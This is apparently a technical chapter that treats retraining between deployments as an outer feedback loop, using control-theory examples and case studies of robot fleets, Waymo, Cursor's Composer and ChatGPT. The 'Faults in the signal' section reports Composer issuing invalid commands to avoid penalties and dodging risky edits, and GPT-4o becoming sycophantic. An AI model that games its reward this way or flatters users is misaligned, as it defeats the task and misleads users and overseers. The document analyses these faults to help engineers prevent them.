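Loss of plasticity does not always cause oscillation. Suppose least squares now supplies the estimate b̂ for the earlier plant yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + buₙ and controller uₙ = −yₙ/b̂. After a long period with b = 1, the estimate is correct and the controller removes any deviation in one step. The output, error and estimate all look perfect, although the estimator has almost stopped adapting.

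Now suppose wear reduces b to 0.2. Each deviation is then 0.8 times the one before, so the output returns smoothly but slowly, taking 11 steps to bring a disturbance below a tenth of its size. If the old data have a total weight of 1,000, the estimate falls to 0.4 only after about 560 disturbances of size 1. Until then, the controller behaves almost like a frozen policy.

If b rises to 2.5 instead, the loop oscillates, as in the earlier example, until the new data outweigh the old. A network with inactive units might not recover even then, because more data may not restore its ability to learn.

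Forgetting can be equally hard to see. A heating controller that trains all summer may lose what it learned about winter while still performing excellently in summer, so the loss doesn't show until the first cold day. Keeping winter data in the replay buffer helps, but Peng and Vidal note that a network can still get worse at old tasks when it starts training on a new one.

Reinforcement learning can fail more visibly. The walking robot collapsed even though the floor never changed, because a policy that keeps learning also keeps changing the data it learns from. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a constant plant will protect a continual learner, or that a stable output means it can still learn.

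A more direct check is to copy the network at regular intervals and train each copy offline on the same simulated fault, such as a locked joint or a weaker motor. If the same number of updates removes a smaller share of the loss from each successive copy, the controller is losing plasticity, even if the plant is running perfectly. Testing another copy on recordings from earlier conditions can reveal forgetting, though only a closed-loop simulation can show whether the network can still control the plant under those conditions.

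## Does retraining between deployments behave like slow adaptation?

Testing a copy of the network offline is an extra precaution for a continual learner but routine for a controller that engineers retrain between releases. Such a controller stays frozen in service, and engineers train the next version on the logs from that service. The next version acts differently, so it produces different logs for training the version after that. The releases therefore form a feedback loop, an *outer loop* around the ordinary control loop.

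Retraining between deployments is slow adaptation in the sense that data from service change the controller's parameters. But a classical adaptive law changes the controller while the plant is still responding to earlier changes, and retraining usually does not. The most similar classical method is *iterative identification and controller redesign*, in which the engineer runs a fixed controller, fits a model of the plant to the data, designs a new controller from that model, and repeats. The textbook *Adaptive Control* presents this as indirect adaptive control in which the controller changes only once every N measurements. Because the policy is frozen during each release, drift and bursting can't develop then, and the danger is in switching to the next release.

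The method works on real machines, though not always at the first attempt. In *Teaching data-driven control* (2023), repeated redesign improved control of a throttle valve, most noticeably at the fourth iteration. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes an industrial mill where engineers rejected a redesigned controller after a trial. They ran another experiment with that controller in the loop, which produced more informative data because the controller was designed to act over a wider range of frequencies. The next controller, designed from these data, passed its trials and reduced the mill's energy use.

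### A model that fits only the old data

One of the failures that Anderson reviews arises because a model of a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers. Two plants illustrate this:

1/(s + 1)  and  1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

The second plant has an extra lag of 0.1 seconds. Suppose the controller multiplies the error by a gain of 1 and the reference is 1. Both outputs then rise smoothly to 0.5 and never differ by more than about 0.06. A little measurement noise could hide the difference, so an engineer might reasonably fit the simpler model to data from either plant.

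An output that stops at half the reference is poor control, and according to the simple model, raising the gain would fix it. With a gain of 100, the model predicts that the output will reach 99 per cent of the reference in about 0.05 seconds without overshooting, but the second plant overshoots by about 58 per cent. If that plant also had a third lag of 0.02 seconds, which would be even harder to notice at low gain, the loop would be unstable at any gain above 67.

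The engineer fitted the model correctly, and it describes the plant well under the old controller. But that controller also helped determine what the engineer could learn from the data, because the loop filters any test signal before it reaches the plant. The same can happen with a learned policy. A robot that has always moved slowly leaves logs with little information about how its arm vibrates at speed. If training on those logs favours faster movement, the next version will enter conditions its data barely cover.

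The remedy is to make small changes and check each one. If the engineer raises the gain from 1 to 5, the simple model still predicts no overshoot, but the second plant overshoots by about 4 per cent. That overshoot does little harm and shows that the model is wrong. Once the engineer adds the extra lag, the model correctly predicts an overshoot of 14 per cent at a gain of 10 and 28 per cent at a gain of 20, so the engineer can decide how far to raise the gain.

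Control engineers call this gradual widening of the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the loop can follow) *windsurfing*, because a beginning windsurfer also starts with gentle movements and tries faster ones after learning how the board responds. A step can also be too small to be informative. For example, the second plant doesn't overshoot at a gain of 2.

### Learning that improves for a few runs and then diverges

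Pausing between updates does not by itself make learning stable. *Iterative learning control* is a method for machines that repeat the same task, such as a robot arm that makes the same weld all day. It uses the error recorded in one run to correct the next. The adaptive version changes the controller's parameters separately for each moment t of the task:

θₖ(t) = θₖ₋₁(t) + ΓΩₖ(t)eₖ(t)

Here k is the run number, e is the error, Ω contains the signals that multiply the parameters, and Γ sets the learning speed. This is also an integrator, but it adds up errors across runs as well as responding to the error in the current run.

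Altın and Barton, in *Rohrs’ Example Revisited*, applied this law to the plant that Rohrs and colleagues had used, in runs of five seconds. If the plant really is the one-second lag that its designer assumes, the error provably goes to zero. With the fast component included, the simulations gave these results:

| Reference | Disturbance | Error from run to run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2 sin 4t | none | falls for 2 runs, then grows until the simulation breaks down |
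| 1.0 | none | falls for 3 runs, then grows |
| 0 | 1.0, constant | falls for about 9 runs, then grows |
| 0.1 | 0.01 sin 8t | falls for about 25 runs, then grows |
| 0.1 | 0.1 sin 4t | varies at first, then falls for the rest of 100 runs |

The second row is the most troubling because an ordinary adaptive controller followed the same constant reference very well. The run-to-run learning also acted on the brief error at the start of each run. Removing that error required fast corrections, at frequencies where the plant lags far more than its model does.

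Early progress can mislead, because the error may fall for several updates before it grows. Suppose the error has a slow part of size 1, which each update halves, and a fast part of size 0.001, which each update multiplies by 1.5 because the correction arrives with the wrong sign. The total falls with each of the first seven updates, to about 0.025. It then rises, and after eighteen updates it exceeds its starting value.

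In the non-adaptive version of the method, a low-pass filter can stop the learning at high frequencies. Altın and Barton warn that filtering has generally worked poorly in adaptive control and may also work poorly in the adaptive version. Retraining a neural network is less direct than the adaptive law, since it usually averages over many different runs and engineers can reject the result. Their simulations are therefore a warning about the outer loop, but don't predict how often it will fail.

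### Systems that retrain on their own deployment data

Several organisations have published accounts of such loops:

| System | New version | Signal that training uses | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 two-armed robots | Every 50 training steps | Success or failure of each attempt | No task had a lower final score | – |
| 96 two-armed robots | Every 500 training steps in the best of three settings tested | Actions from successful attempts | Some versions were worse than the starting policy | Tests on two robots outside the fleet |
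| Waymo's driverless cars | No interval given | An automatic critic's judgement of the driving | Cars passed stopped school buses, even after a software update | Reports from a school district |
| Composer, Cursor's coding model | As often as every five hours | Users' reactions | The model avoided risky edits | Monitoring of how often it edited code |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Five major updates in about a year | Several rewards, including users' ratings | Flattery and excessive agreement | Feedback and usage after release |

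The robots and cars are controllers in the strict sense, because each measures a physical plant and acts on it in a closed loop. Composer and ChatGPT are not controllers in this sense, although Composer does run commands and read the results. Neither has to stabilise a machine with lags and vibrations, so neither can have too high a gain in the classical sense. They still illustrate the outer loop, because users' responses to one version help train the next.

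In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and brewing tea. The robots worked for four hours and together produced about 60 hours of data, including corrections by human operators. The average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, with the largest gains on tasks that took several minutes. The robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps, which is close to continual learning, although each robot ran a fixed version between updates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule may not suit long-term learning and that the method has no explicit model of safety.

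In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), human operators reset the scene for 96 robots and marked each attempt as a success or failure, but gave no new demonstrations. After a failure, the training program searched recordings of successful attempts for similar situations and trained on those more often. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

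In tests with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7 per cent, but the same loop without the search for similar situations reached 64.2 per cent, well below the starting policy. Training on a log that contains only successes can therefore make a policy worse, perhaps because most of the log shows the easy parts of the task.

The interval between updates also affected the success rate, which was 75 per cent with a new policy every 100 training steps, 86.7 per cent with one every 500 and 80 per cent with one every 1,500. Very frequent updates may leave too little experience from each version, while infrequent ones keep the robots running an old policy for longer. Each rate comes from 120 trials, so the difference between 86.7 and 80 per cent could be due to chance.

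Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more cautious retraining process. A learned critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them, and tests the new version in simulation, releasing it only if it passes a safety review. The simulation has to be closed-loop because surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves (Waymo, 2026).

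These checks did not guarantee that an update would fix the problem it targeted. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November to stop its cars from passing school buses, but that Austin officials pointed to at least three later incidents. The update may have changed ordinary code rather than retrained a network. Waymo and the school district then worked together to collect data on school buses, which makes sense when normal driving contains too few examples.

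### Faults in the signal

Frequent retraining can reinforce the wrong behavior, as it did with the coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one version of the training discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

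The second, less obvious fault was that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward was for the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop. Making fewer edits also produced less data about which edits would have worked, much as an adaptive law learns little from a plant whose signals barely change. The team noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

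Jackson and colleagues argue that frequent updates help because the data then come from nearly the same model that is being trained. They also test every version against a set of benchmarks before release. In a comparison with live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

A higher acceptance rate after retraining may not mean that users accept more suggestions. A case study by the software company ZenML describes Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, which had an update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. One version showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

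ChatGPT had slower updates and more checks, but an overly flattering version still reached its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

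The offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday feedback and usage had made the flattery clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

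The user trial was a weak check because it measured something close to what training had just begun to reward. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted by a user in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). If people enjoy flattery at first and grow tired of it later, a short trial favours the wrong version however many people take part.

### What staged release and rollback add

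A *staged release* sends a new version to a few machines or users first and to the rest only if it performs well. A *rollback* restores the previous version. The classical adaptive laws had neither, because they applied each update directly to the only plant and did not store earlier settings. In the scalar example, the gain passes its stability limit after about twenty minutes. An engineer who had saved the gain at ten minutes, when it was about 13, could have restored a stable loop.

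A rollback helps only if it is fast enough for the plant. The unstable loop in that example oscillates with a period of 0.7 seconds, so a rollback that takes a day, or even a minute, is too slow. A physical machine also needs an automatic way to stop safely or switch to a trusted controller.

Rare faults can easily go undetected in the first stage. Suppose a new version causes a dangerous movement once every 100,000 hours of operation. A trial of 100 robots running for 100 hours each has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. After release to 10,000 robots, the movement would occur about once every ten hours across the fleet.

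Other faults appear only on a large scale. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars had to cross junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) explains that the cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests came in faster than usual and formed a backlog, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo suspended its service across the city until Sunday evening. The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, according to the version of Waymo's statement in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025).

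The backlog shows what a staged release can miss, though it was not a retraining fault. Suppose each car sends the staff one question every ten minutes, and the staff can answer ten a minute. With 50 cars, five questions arrive each minute and no car waits long. With 200 cars, twenty arrive each minute, and after an hour 600 are unanswered. Neither a test of a single car nor a trial with 50 would reveal the problem.

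Performance can also drift over a long series of releases. If each version is 1 per cent worse than the last and the tests can't detect such a small difference, performance falls by about 40 per cent after 50 releases. At one release every five hours, that takes less than eleven days. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older release, as well as with the latest one, would reveal this decline.

Rolling back the weights does not remove the old version's effect on the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example through several models. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Responses with that personality made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so their rate of goblin mentions was about 78 times that of other responses.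 The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the habit appeared there too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it.

Such delays can destabilise the outer loop even when every correction is sensible. Suppose each release subtracts from its behaviour the whole error that its data show. With data from the latest release, one update removes the error. With data from the release before that, the errors follow

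eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − eₖ₋₁

and an initial error of 1 in two successive releases leads to 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. The behaviour swings from one extreme to the other and back every six releases, without ever settling. Correcting only a quarter of the error each time makes it die away without swinging, at the price of several more releases with the fault.
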